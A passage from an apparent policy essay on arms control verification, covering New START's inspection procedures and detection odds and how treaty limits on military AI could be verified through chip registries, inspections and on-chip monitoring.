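| Low | High | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 |

Long-range missiles were once hard to tell apart from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on the missiles, but Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on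 limits. Other scholars credit better satellites for this change. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence could already observe the launch sites in 1962 but could not tell the programmes apart, and that a 1971 estimate attributed the later ability to do so to differences between the rockets themselves.

The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, and all three failed. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and both countries were coming to depend on satellites for many purposes. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could reveal too much. The contrast with ballistic missiles is the study's most persuasive comparison, because the same two governments signed a treaty limiting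 those missiles in June 1979, while the first round of anti-satellite talks was stalled. Poor relations therefore cannot easily explain why they succeeded with one technology and failed with the other.

The complete study covers 24 technologies in 29 episodes, some dating back centuries. It counts 23 episodes as strong support for its theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral. Only one of the five episodes in the dead zone produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification provisions.

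No case contradicts the theory, which deserves some suspicion, especially because its authors also scored the cases. They count motor vehicles as strong support because these are in the dead zone and no agreement limits them, but the summary of results does not record that any government considered one. Early firearms and hypersonic vehicles also lack agreements, and the authors rate those cases neutral because states had other reasons not to want limits. States could have had such reasons for motor vehicles too. Without motor vehicles, four cases support the dead zone.

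Vaynman and Volpe place military AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to meet "insurmountable challenges". Any sign of a system's purpose would be hidden in its code. No state would show that code to a rival, because the same methods may run many of the state's other weapons and its companies' products. They suggest regulating behaviour instead of possession.

Vaynman and Volpe's forecast treats AI as one technology, but their study excludes anything that can only be a component of a weapon, such as a microprocessor. Different kinds of military AI fall at different points on the two scales. General-purpose models are firmly in the dead zone, and so is targeting software that shares its methods with commercial image recognition. Small drones are there too, although the study rates military drones as distinguishable until 2006, when cheap civilian models began to make them harder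 to tell apart. An uncrewed warship is much easier to tell from a cargo ship, whatever software it runs, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warships without inspections. AI in nuclear command is harder to place. The command system has no civilian use and does only one job, so it should count as niche, but few systems are more sensitive, and no nuclear power would let a rival examine its software.

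### Building in a difference

The missile case also shows that distinguishability can change, so it may be possible to create it deliberately. Hickey's example is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. He says the treaty was possible because both sides thought these missiles were destabilising and were confident they could recognise them.

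The Soviet SS-20 missile, which the INF Treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed, looked the same from outside. According to Fujimoto and Benz, specialists built a detector that told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. They add that no comparable physical measurement exists for AI.

Hickey suggests that states could separate military from civilian AI at the design stage, by using narrow, specialised models in weapons and keeping general ones for the economy. He cites the American Aegis missile defence system, which could stop short- and medium-range missiles but was of little use against Russia's long-range ones. Russia could therefore see that it was not the target, and Vladimir Putin supported the system's deployment in 2009. A general model might learn to track both kinds of missile, which would remove that reassurance. Since the industry is building ever more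 general models, Hickey concludes that limits on weapon platforms are more workable than limits on models. He wrote the paper at OpenAI, which sells models, not platforms, so the conclusion suits his employer. But he gives a good reason for it, which is that hardware is specialised and expensive to convert, and he concedes that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a weapon is running.

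Applied to the 10,000 drones, his approach would mean building remotely piloted drones without a processor that can recognise targets. The update would then have no effect, and breakout would take as long as fitting new hardware. The drones would also perform worse, because a drone that depends on its pilot's radio link is useless once an enemy jams the link. The superpowers had their own reason to separate their missiles from their space rockets, because a silo protects a missile from attack. With drones, there are military and commercial reasons to put more computing power on board, so states would have to give up some of that benefit to make their weapons easier to tell apart.

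### Are chips like fissile material?

Many writers think the nuclear comparison is misleading. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the usual objections. Besides the differences that Kissinger and Allison named, critics argue that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapon, that it is hard to detect, and that experts disagree about its dangers. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) states the case most strongly. Power stations run on low-enriched uranium and bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, but civilian and military AI are "identical technologies with different deployment contexts", so the paper concludes that it is impossible to restrict one while permitting the other.

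A limit could count chips, because AI depends on them and they are physical and scarce. Making the most advanced ones requires machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Hickey notes that in 2024 only the Dutch company ASML could build these machines. It had few customers, and governments already controlled its exports. Large numbers of chips also use a great deal of electricity and water and give off heat, which satellites and other sensors may detect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes nuclear monitoring as centred on nuclear materials and the vehicles that deliver the weapons. Chips would take the place of the materials, so the precedent for limiting them is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with its safeguards on uranium and plutonium, rather than New START, which did not limit such materials.

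Civilian and military nuclear technology were harder to separate than *The Tragedy of Productivity* implies. Reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium differ, but the same plant can produce either, and Vaynman and Volpe rate nuclear technology as hard to distinguish on all four of their tests. Inspection was acceptable because the nuclear industry was isolated from other civilian and military work. When West German officials objected to safeguards in 1967, they feared that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but did not mention any risk to the rest of their armed forces. A large data centre may serve banks, hospitals and an intelligence agency at the same time, so an inspector there could learn much more. For chips, this mixing of uses is a greater obstacle than the difficulty of telling civilian from military technology. An agreement would depend on a way to check chips without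 exposing the work they do.

Chips also differ from nuclear material in a way that no inspection method would change. Every bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, so limiting the material also limits the number of bombs. The number of chips a state has limits how many large models it can train and how many copies it can run in its data centres at once. But once it has trained a model small enough to run on a drone, it can copy that model to every drone it owns without using the training chips again.

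## How New START was verified

The United States and Russia each used their own satellites and other sensors, which arms control treaties call national technical means, to check that the other was keeping to New START's limits. Each promised not to interfere with the other's systems. Satellites can count silos, bombers and submarines in port, but they cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. For warhead counts, the two governments relied on reports they had to send each other and on inspectors who could check whether the reports were true.

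Inspectors had a harder task under New START than under START I, which assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that START I's inspectors only had to confirm that a missile carried no more than its assigned number. New START counted actual warheads, so inspectors had to check on site how many there were. Even so, the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016) describes New START's verification system as a whole as less costly and complex than START I's.

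### What each side reported

Twice a year, each government sent the other an updated database of its missiles, launchers and bombers. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the database had to include the total number of deployed warheads, the numbers on land-based and submarine missiles, and the number at each missile and submarine base. Inspectors could not count every warhead in a country, but they could test the national total by visiting individual bases and checking their figures.

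Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, a permanent code that its owner put on it and reported to the other side. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* required the owner to repeat a missile's code on its canister and, once the missile was deployed, on or near its launcher, where inspectors could read it. If inspectors found a missile whose code was not in the database, the other side had not declared it.

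Each side had to notify the other when a weapon changed location or status, which kept the database current between updates. These notifications also helped each side estimate how many warheads the other had deployed. For example, if Russia moved a loaded missile into storage or took the missiles off a submarine before a long overhaul, their warheads no longer counted as deployed, and the United States could adjust its estimate.

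The two sides also exchanged telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight. Each year they agreed to cover the same number of launches on each side, up to five. None of the three central limits depended on telemetry, since a missile's performance did not affect how many warheads New START counted on it. The exchange let each side learn more about the other's missiles than it needed to check those limits.

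A joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, dealt with questions about carrying out the treaty. It had to meet at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise. Many of these questions were very detailed, such as whether a host could use its own radiation detectors during an inspection, or where the boundary of an inspection site should run after the owner stopped using some of its buildings for missiles.

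### One inspection

Each side could make 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could check the warheads on a missile. The other eight were Type Two inspections, which covered non-deployed weapons, such as missiles in storage, and weapons the owner said it had eliminated.

Before American inspectors checked a missile in a Russian silo, the United States gave at least 32 hours' notice that they were coming, but did not say where they would go. The inspectors flew to an agreed airport in civilian clothes, and at least two of them had to speak Russian. Russian escorts examined their equipment, which included measuring tapes, torches and 100 tamper-proof seals. The inspectors could not use their own phones or computers at the site.

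Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the type of inspection and the base. The base then had one hour to put restrictions in place. Its staff could not open closed silo doors, start putting warheads on missiles or taking them off, or remove missiles or any container large enough to hold one. The restrictions were meant to stop the base from moving missiles or warheads to match a false declaration while the inspectors travelled there, which could take up to 24 hours.

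Russian officers at the base declared how many re-entry vehicles each of its deployed missiles carried. The Americans chose a missile to inspect only after this declaration. The freeze then ended for the rest of the base but continued at the chosen silo until the inspectors reached it.

The inspectors next had to confirm they were at the right silo. They used a satellite navigation receiver supplied by the escorts. The inspectors had tested it at the airport against two points with known coordinates, one chosen by each side, and then sealed it in a case. The silo passed if the reading was within 12 seconds of the declared latitude and longitude. Twelve seconds of latitude is about 370 metres, so the test could not always distinguish neighbouring silos, a limitation the parties accepted in the annex.

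The inspectors stood no more than 50 metres away and watched the silo door open. The Russians could then remove the missile's front section, which holds the re-entry vehicles, and prepare it in a closed room, out of the Americans' sight. The Americans could first check that the room held no other re-entry vehicles, and then watch or seal every exit. When the front section was ready, with a cover over each re-entry vehicle, each inspector had up to 15 minutes to count them from no more than five metres away. Afterwards the team could search the room again, in case someone had taken a re-entry vehicle off and left it there.

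A front section can also carry objects that are not warheads. If the Russians said a covered shape was one of these, they had to satisfy the inspectors that it was not nuclear, and they could do so with a neutron detector. They first measured the natural background twice and took the average, B. The object passed if its average reading was no higher than B + 4√B. With a background of 100 counts, the threshold was 100 + 4 × 10 = 140. Random counts of this kind typically vary by about the square root of their average, so a non-nuclear object would rarely fail.

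The visit ended with a written report. If the inspectors had a question about an object or a building, a Russian escort photographed it from an angle both sides had agreed on. Representatives of both sides signed the prints and attached them to the report. The team leader could record any disagreement in the report, and the escort could reply there.

### What a random check can find

Ten missiles a year are a small sample of a force of several hundred, but inspecting them could still deter cheating because inspectors could compare what they found with what had been declared. New START did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, so an inspector who counted six on one missile could not tell from that number alone whether the country was complying. But if officers at the base had just declared four, the inspector would know that the declaration was false.

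A country over the limit of 1,550 warheads had to understate the number at one or more bases, because its declared total could not exceed the limit and the figures for its bases had to add up to that total. If officers at one of those bases gave arriving inspectors honest figures, the figures would be hard to reconcile with the country's latest update. If the officers lied, they had to hope that the inspectors picked a missile they had described truthfully.

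Suppose a tenth of a country's missiles carry more warheads than the country has declared. The chance that a randomly chosen missile matches its declaration is then 0.9. The chance that all ten missiles inspected in a year match is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the chance of finding at least one false declaration is about 65 per cent. Over two years, with 20 inspections, it is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of cheating.

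| Share of missiles with undeclared warheads | Chance of discovery after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

The calculation assumes that inspectors use all ten visits on missiles, that every missile is equally likely to be chosen each time, that the share of overloaded missiles stays the same, and that inspectors never miscount. It also assumes that the host cannot unload a missile after inspectors choose it and before they count its warheads. Some of these assumptions make detection look more likely than it was. Inspectors could not reach a submarine on patrol, for instance, so a country could put its extra warheads on submarines at sea, although these would eventually have to return to port. But inspectors did not have to choose at random, and could go to a base where satellites had shown unusual activity.

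The lower rows of the table show cheating that would matter more. If a country with 400 missiles put two undeclared warheads on a tenth of them, it would exceed its declared total by 80 warheads, or about five per cent of the limit. If it did the same on one per cent of them, the excess would be eight warheads on four missiles, and inspectors would probably miss them for years. The system was therefore good at catching cheating that might have been worth the trouble, but poor at catching an excess of a few warheads.

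The State Department also says that inspections deter false declarations, because a government that makes one risks being caught. This is plausible, but nobody can measure the effect, because a government that was deterred from cheating looks the same as one that never meant to cheat.

### Transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals do not use inspection more often, even if it works well, because an inspector may learn things that would help in a war. Vaynman and Volpe later applied this transparency-security trade-off to whole technologies. Most theories of arms races instead blame the fear of secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman object that a state can dispel this fear whenever it likes by letting the other side inspect.

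They set this out in a mathematical model with two states, one that could arm and one that wants to stop it. In each period, a secret attempt to arm costs the first state k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state notices the attempt with probability τ. If it succeeds, the new weapons are visible to everyone. The arming state will keep to a suitable deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

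S is the benefit the deal creates compared with its collapse, G is how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and δ, a number below one, discounts the future. The left side is what the state stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is detected. The right side is what it can expect to gain, minus the cost of trying.

The condition sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. With invented values of δ = 0.95, λ = 0.2, k = 0.1, S = 2 and G = 5, the monitoring state must have at least a 31 per cent chance of noticing a failed attempt. If the new weapons are worth more, so that G = 8, the minimum rises to 68 per cent. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden weapons matter much more when the other side has none. New START's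 limit of 1,550 therefore needed relatively little monitoring, and its sampling of ten missiles a year could be enough.

There is also a maximum that a state can safely reveal, which Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement. The more a state reveals, the better its rival would do in a war or an arms race, and past a certain point the rival would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum lies below this maximum. They show that without this trade-off a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because a state would have no reason to refuse the inspections its rival needed.

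Coe and Vaynman test the idea on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, on the great powers between the world wars, and on the Cold War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Iraq feared the United States would use those inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France refused to rely on Germany's word without inspections. The naval treaties of the period needed no inspectors, because spies could count large warships. Most Cold War agreements also covered only weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

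There is good historical evidence that governments worried about what inspectors would see, but it is harder to show that this worry decided the outcome. By Coe and Vaynman's own account, Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, which would have given it another reason to keep inspectors at a distance. Domestic politics may also matter. In a 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make agreements between enemies possible.

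The covers on re-entry vehicles show how a negotiator can ease the trade-off. A re-entry vehicle's shape and size may give clues to its accuracy and to the design of the warhead inside, which neither side wanted to disclose, but the limit depended only on the number. A cover hides the shape and leaves the number visible, so it removes much of the risk to the host while preserving almost all of the inspector's ability to detect cheating. In the model's terms, it raises the maximum safe level of transparency without raising the minimum needed for verification.

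The host could cheat by using a cover large enough to hide two re-entry vehicles, so the annex let inspectors look at the covers before the host put them on, and measure those with a fixed shape. The host pointed the neutron detector only at objects it had declared non-nuclear, and could put up shields to block neutrons from the real warheads. Inspectors could therefore confirm that an object was non-nuclear without taking a reading from a weapon. The host also took the photographs and supplied the navigation receiver, and inspectors were allowed to check both. Most of the annex consists of similar bargains between inspection and secrecy, which is why it needed pages of instructions for a simple count of re-entry vehicles.

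### The record

By the time Russia suspended the treaty, the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, or almost six a day. The treaty allowed 36 inspections a year, which comes to 324 over the nine full years before the pandemic, so both sides had used nearly all of their inspections until then.

The two sides also had disputes. Russia, for example, complained about the US Navy's disabled submarine launch tubes. Under the annex, Russian inspectors could watch a disabled tube while the Americans prepared it for viewing, and examine any equipment removed from it. This could show that the tube was unable to launch a missile that day, but not how long a shipyard would need to restore it. A 2025 US law funded the reopening of the tubes, which suggests that the complaint had some substance.

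In 2020 the two governments agreed to halt inspections and meetings of the Commission because of the pandemic. Declarations and notifications continued. The NTI recounts that Russia refused when the United States tried to restart inspections in the second half of 2022. In January 2023 the State Department reported that the refusal violated the treaty. Russia's last declaration had been one warhead below the limit, and the department could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the limit throughout 2022. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that officials thought Russia was probably under the limit at the end of 2022, and that any earlier excess would not have been militarily significant.

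President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation, and Russia gave formal notice a week later. According to Liang and Kimball, Putin's conditions for returning were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that France and Britain join arms control talks. Neither condition concerned how the inspections worked. Russia promised to respect the central limits but stopped sending data and notifications. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and asked for an emergency meeting of the Commission, but Russia refused. The United States then withheld its own data update in March and stopped sending notifications in June.

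From then on, American officials could report only that they had seen no evidence of a large breach. The State Department gave the most detailed assessment in its January 2025 report. It had "high confidence" that Russia did not go far beyond the limits in 2024, but judged that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit slightly for part of the year. In December 2024 Russia repeated its promise to keep to the limits but declined to discuss the American concerns.

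The department's decision not to certify compliance is weaker than a finding that Russia broke the limit. The department gave two reasons for it. Russia's last declaration was so close to the limit that one more missile with two warheads would have exceeded it, and the department had no new information. The rest of its evidence is in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot judge it. The report also concludes that the violations did not threaten American security. Russia's refusal to allow inspections and provide data was not in doubt, because Russia had announced it.

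Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, told the newspaper Kommersant that she was puzzled by the argument that resuming it would benefit only the United States. CISAC reprinted the interview as *Conversation on high ceilings*. Russia had also lost its inspections and data, though it may have lost less. Coe and Vaynman point out that a country with a free press has already made much of its military information public. The United States publishes a good deal about its nuclear forces in budgets and congressional hearings, so Russia had less need of inspectors to follow American forces than the United States had to follow Russian ones.

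### What was still visible without inspectors

After 2023, US satellites could still watch known missile fields, air bases and submarine ports. Loading warheads on a large scale would have required months of visible work at many of these sites. The department could therefore rule out a large breach with high confidence, even after almost two years without Russian data and nearly five without an inspection.

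American analysts could no longer settle small questions. Without a new declaration, they had no agreed figure to start from. Without notifications, they could see a missile leave its base but had to infer whether it was going into storage or being swapped for another. They also could not check their estimates against a real count. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the judgement that Russia might briefly have exceeded the limit rested on national technical means, so these can at least raise a suspicion about a small number of warheads.

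Inspections might not have answered the question either. The State Department concedes that the return of inspections, data and notifications would not have removed all uncertainty about the number of Russian warheads in 2024. If the excess was on one per cent of Russia's missiles, a full year of inspections would have had about one chance in ten of finding it, as the detection table shows. The declarations would have helped more, because Russia would have had to admit the excess or put a false number in writing.

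The Federation thinks American, Russian or Chinese inspectors are unlikely to visit each other's bases soon. One of its researchers and Igor Morić of Princeton University have therefore proposed "Cooperative Technical Means". Governments would use their own or commercial satellites to count each other's fixed and mobile missile launchers and to track the number and location of heavy bombers.

Such an arrangement could support limits like New START's 700 and 800, but not a count of the warheads on each missile. Negotiators could again assign each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, as START I did. Warheads could then be calculated from a satellite count of launchers, with much less need for inspectors to look under nose cones. The total would be much less accurate, however, because many missiles carry fewer warheads than they can hold. The Federation of American Scientists estimates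 that American submarine missiles, which can hold eight warheads, carry four or five on average, so counting each one at capacity would overstate the warheads on submarines by 60 to 100 per cent.

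## Whether limits on military AI could be verified

Under New START, each side declared its forces and inspectors checked a sample. Most proposals for verifying limits on AI would apply the same method to computer chips. They suit the large general-purpose models that companies train on thousands of chips. Autonomous weapons need different methods, because the software that lets a drone attack by itself can run on one small processor. Baker and colleagues concede that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

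Verifying limits on large models can be divided into four checks. A verifier has to confirm that chip owners did the work they declared, that this work followed the rules, that nobody used the declared chips for anything else, and that nobody has a large stock of undeclared chips. A government that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so thorough inspection of declared data centres achieves little if a rival can build a secret one.

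### Keeping track of chips

The simplest method is a registry in which every owner reports how many AI chips it has and where they are, and updates the entry when it sells or moves them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that governments could set one up in less than a year. Inspectors would then visit data centres, check the identifiers on a random sample of chips, and set up cameras and guards at the exits to stop the owner from removing chips. START I similarly let inspectors monitor the gates of missile plants.

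Sampling would work well against a government that moved declared chips to a secret site. Suppose a country declares two million chips and diverts 145,000 of them, or 7.25 per cent. If inspectors pick 50 chips at random from the registry and ask to see them, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.9275^50, or about 98 per cent. This assumes that the owner cannot forge identifiers or bring a chip back before the inspectors arrive. Sampling would not detect chips that were never in the registry.

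New chips are fairly easy to register because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three firms make the high-speed memory they need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre, and in the worst case governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for the most advanced chips is infeasible today.

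The chips that already exist are harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, but matched only 15 per cent to specific buildings. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large facilities, so governments with access to sales records and intelligence should do better, but the next calculation shows that they would have to do much better.

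### Could a state hide a training run?

Take a model that needs 5 × 10^26 calculations to train. Each chip can do 10^15 calculations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, and the developer wants to finish in 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. The number of chips it needs is

5 × 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 145,000

At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw about 200 megawatts, roughly as much as 180,000 American homes. They would cost about $4.3 billion at $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for Nvidia's H100. Scher and Thiergart assume that a government determined to cheat would spend billions. The chips would be only 0.7 per cent of the world's stock. A registry that covered 99 per cent of all chips would still miss about 200,000, more than enough for this run.

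A single site of this size would be hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, and this one would be twenty times larger. But satellites cannot distinguish AI chips from ordinary servers. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and most of the industry's electricity is used for work other than AI. A government could therefore put the chips in a known building and describe it as an ordinary data centre, and only an inspector inside could show otherwise.

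A state could also build data centers under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalent chips and finds that power and cooling would be manageable. Satellites would probably not detect the heat unless the water was shallow and calm. Repairs would be the main difficulty. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 145,000 chips would have one about every 21 minutes. Not every interruption needs a technician, but many common faults require someone to unplug a connector or clean a cable, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule on the seabed.

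A 200-megawatt underwater project would also be on a new scale. Microsoft's best-known underwater capsule drew 240 kilowatts, so the project would need more than 800 capsules like it. Teague and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and other countries could track those ships. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheater would more likely build underground or inside what looks like a factory.

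A government trying to cheat might also avoid large sites by using distributed training, in which several data centres work on one model and exchange their results over a network. Scher and Thiergart expect governments to be able to spread a training run over clusters of about 5,000 chips. Each cluster would draw roughly 6 megawatts, which is below what satellites reliably detect. If slower connections added 30 per cent to the work, a figure they use for illustration, the run would need about 188,000 chips at 38 sites. Google has trained models across several data centres, but these had fast links between them and were far larger than 5,000 chips. Nobody has publicly shown that 38 small, secret sites could train a frontier model. Each site would also need its own staff, electricity and deliveries, and the discovery of one might expose the others.

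Patience would help too. If the developer could wait 300 days, it would need only 48,000 chips and 68 megawatts at any one time.

Better algorithms change the answer most. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. They also cite a figure showing that calculations per watt increase by a factor of 1.6 each year. The table applies both rates to the example, still assuming a 100-day run.

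| Years from now | Chips needed, at today's speed | Power with today's chips | Power with newer chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145,000 | 203 MW | 203 MW |
| 1 | 48,000 | 68 MW | 42 MW |
| 2 | 16,000 | 23 MW | 9 MW |
| 3 | 5,400 | 8 MW | 2 MW |

Within two or three years, one building too small for satellites to detect reliably could train a model as capable as the original. The rates are uncertain, and a secret project would have to obtain the better algorithms and, for the last column, the newer chips. But even at half the pace, this would be possible within a few years. Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude, in general terms, that as training needs less computation, it will become impossible to find hidden data centres before it becomes impossible to monitor known ones.

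How hard a limit is to verify depends on its purpose. If governments want to restrain only the most advanced models at any given time, they can keep watching the largest clusters, which will probably continue to produce the most capable systems. If they want to keep a particular ability out of military hands, such as help with designing a biological weapon, they have to lower the threshold for inspection every year, until inspectors are visiting small companies and universities. Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to gain time for defences, and do not think it can hold back a fixed ability indefinitely.

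### Checking what declared chips do

Once inspectors have located the chips, they still have to find out what they are being used for. An inspector walking through a data center would see much the same thing whether the model being trained will write advertisements or plan cyberattacks.

One method is to repeat part of the training run. The developer keeps a log of the run, with the code, the data and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. The verifier picks segments at random, reruns them on chips that both sides trust, and compares the results. If the developer divides the 100-day run into 10,000 segments and the verifier repeats 50, this takes 0.5 per cent of the original computation, or about 720 chips running for 100 days. If five per cent of the segments were false, the verifier would have about a 92 per cent chance of picking at least one (1 − 0.95^50).

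That calculation assumes that a false segment always fails the test. But two runs of the same work can differ slightly even without cheating, so the verifier has to accept approximate matches, and researchers have found ways to forge segments that pass. Baker and colleagues list further tests against such forgeries as an unsolved research problem. Repeating the work also confirms only that the declared work took place, not that the chips did nothing else.

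To check how declared chips are used, the verifier could measure how much electricity they use and compare it with what the declared work should need. But if the measurements account for chip use only to within ten per cent, a country with 1.45 million declared chips could hide the whole training run in the unexplained remainder. A developer could also disguise training as inference, the ordinary running of a finished model. In Scher and Thiergart's example, chips are 40 per cent busy in training and 20 per cent busy in inference. Slowing the training to match would double its length, which a government might accept.

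Devices on the cables between chips could record the data passing through them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture a cluster's traffic for later verification. The design is schematic and does not cover undeclared chips, which would require other methods. Recording the traffic between individual chips would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues explain that manufacturers would have to redesign some of the fastest and most secret hardware in the data centre.

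The chips could also record their own use. A feature called secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software, which could keep a signed record of every job. Chips could also block jobs that break the rules. Another proposal would verify a chip's location by having it answer signals from servers in known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres of the server. All of this depends on a secret key stored in the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could sign false records, or have another device answer from the declared location.

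Existing chips are probably not secure enough. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with little money have broken the security features of leading companies. A government could bring far more skill and would have the chips in its possession. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. The world now has about five times as many AI chips, so replacing them all at that price would cost around $600 billion. Waiting for owners to replace old chips on their usual schedule would be cheaper but take years.

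Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder method of verifying restrictions on training. Large training runs need fast connections among thousands of chips, while a finished model can answer text questions on a small group of them. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, allow fast connections inside each group and only slow ones between groups, and use cameras to check that nobody changes the cables. They would not need to see any code. The method would make some permitted work slower or impossible, particularly with images and video, and new training techniques that need less communication could defeat it.

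### Whistleblowers and interviews

A large project also needs many people, and some of them may report violations. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. If each of 300 people had an independent one per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. With 30 people, the chance falls to 26 per cent. Real chances are not independent, because a government would choose loyal staff and punish anyone it suspected. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet employees regularly and in person, so that a potential whistleblower does not have to seek them out.

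Interviews could catch even people who want to reveal nothing, because a large group would have to keep its false story consistent. Both methods would become less useful as AI does more of the engineering, although people would still have to build and maintain the data centre and give the orders.

### How ready the methods are

The times in the table are estimates of how long development and installation would take with serious effort. They come from Scher and Thiergart (2024), except in the last row, which follows Baker and colleagues.

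| Method | State of development | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry, satellite images | Existing technology | Under a year |
| Inspectors who count chips | Existing technology | Under a year |
| Shared monitoring of entrances and exits | Existing technology | Under two years |
| Power measurements, with brief access to code | Works in research without an adversary | Under two years |
| Secure monitoring processor added to existing chips | Early designs | One to three years |
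| Chips that prove their location | Simple in principle, security unproven | Two to four years |
| New chips with strong built-in monitoring | Weaker versions on sale | Two to five years |
| Repetition of work in a trusted data centre | Research protocols, no such data centre | Possibly years |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | In use in other fields | Little preparation |

Methods that can find and count chips reveal little about how the chips are used, and most of the methods that reveal more are unfinished. In one pilot, however, the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined used security features in existing chips to test a model confidentially. The parties were cooperating, so the pilot is weak evidence that the features would withstand a hostile government. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the technical methods still had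 to be built or tested against attack, and expected that a determined government could evade them until then.

### Data centres with secrets

The trade-off between transparency and security is more severe in a data centre than in a missile silo. An inspector who copied an AI model's weights would have the model itself, whereas inspectors who saw a Russian missile gained only information about it.

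Even a registry of locations carries some risk, because it would also be a list of targets for sabotage. Governments accepted a comparable risk when the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were (Baker 2023, cited in Baker and colleagues). Monitoring devices are more worrying, since a device that can read a data centre's traffic could also spy on it, and one that can switch off chips could disable them in a war. Both sides would have to examine the design, and the host would have to take apart a random sample of the devices to check that they matched it.

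Baker and colleagues describe the most promising approach, a small computer cluster inside two layers of protection. The verifier would supply and operate the computers, while the host would control the room around them and everything that left it. The cluster could take in sensitive code and data and release little more than a verdict on compliance. Under New START, hosts similarly covered re-entry vehicles so that inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their shape.

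A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 trillion bits. A thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most a thousand bits, far too few to copy the model. They could still reveal something important, such as whether the host is training a model on submarine data, so both sides would have to agree on the questions as well as the number of answers.

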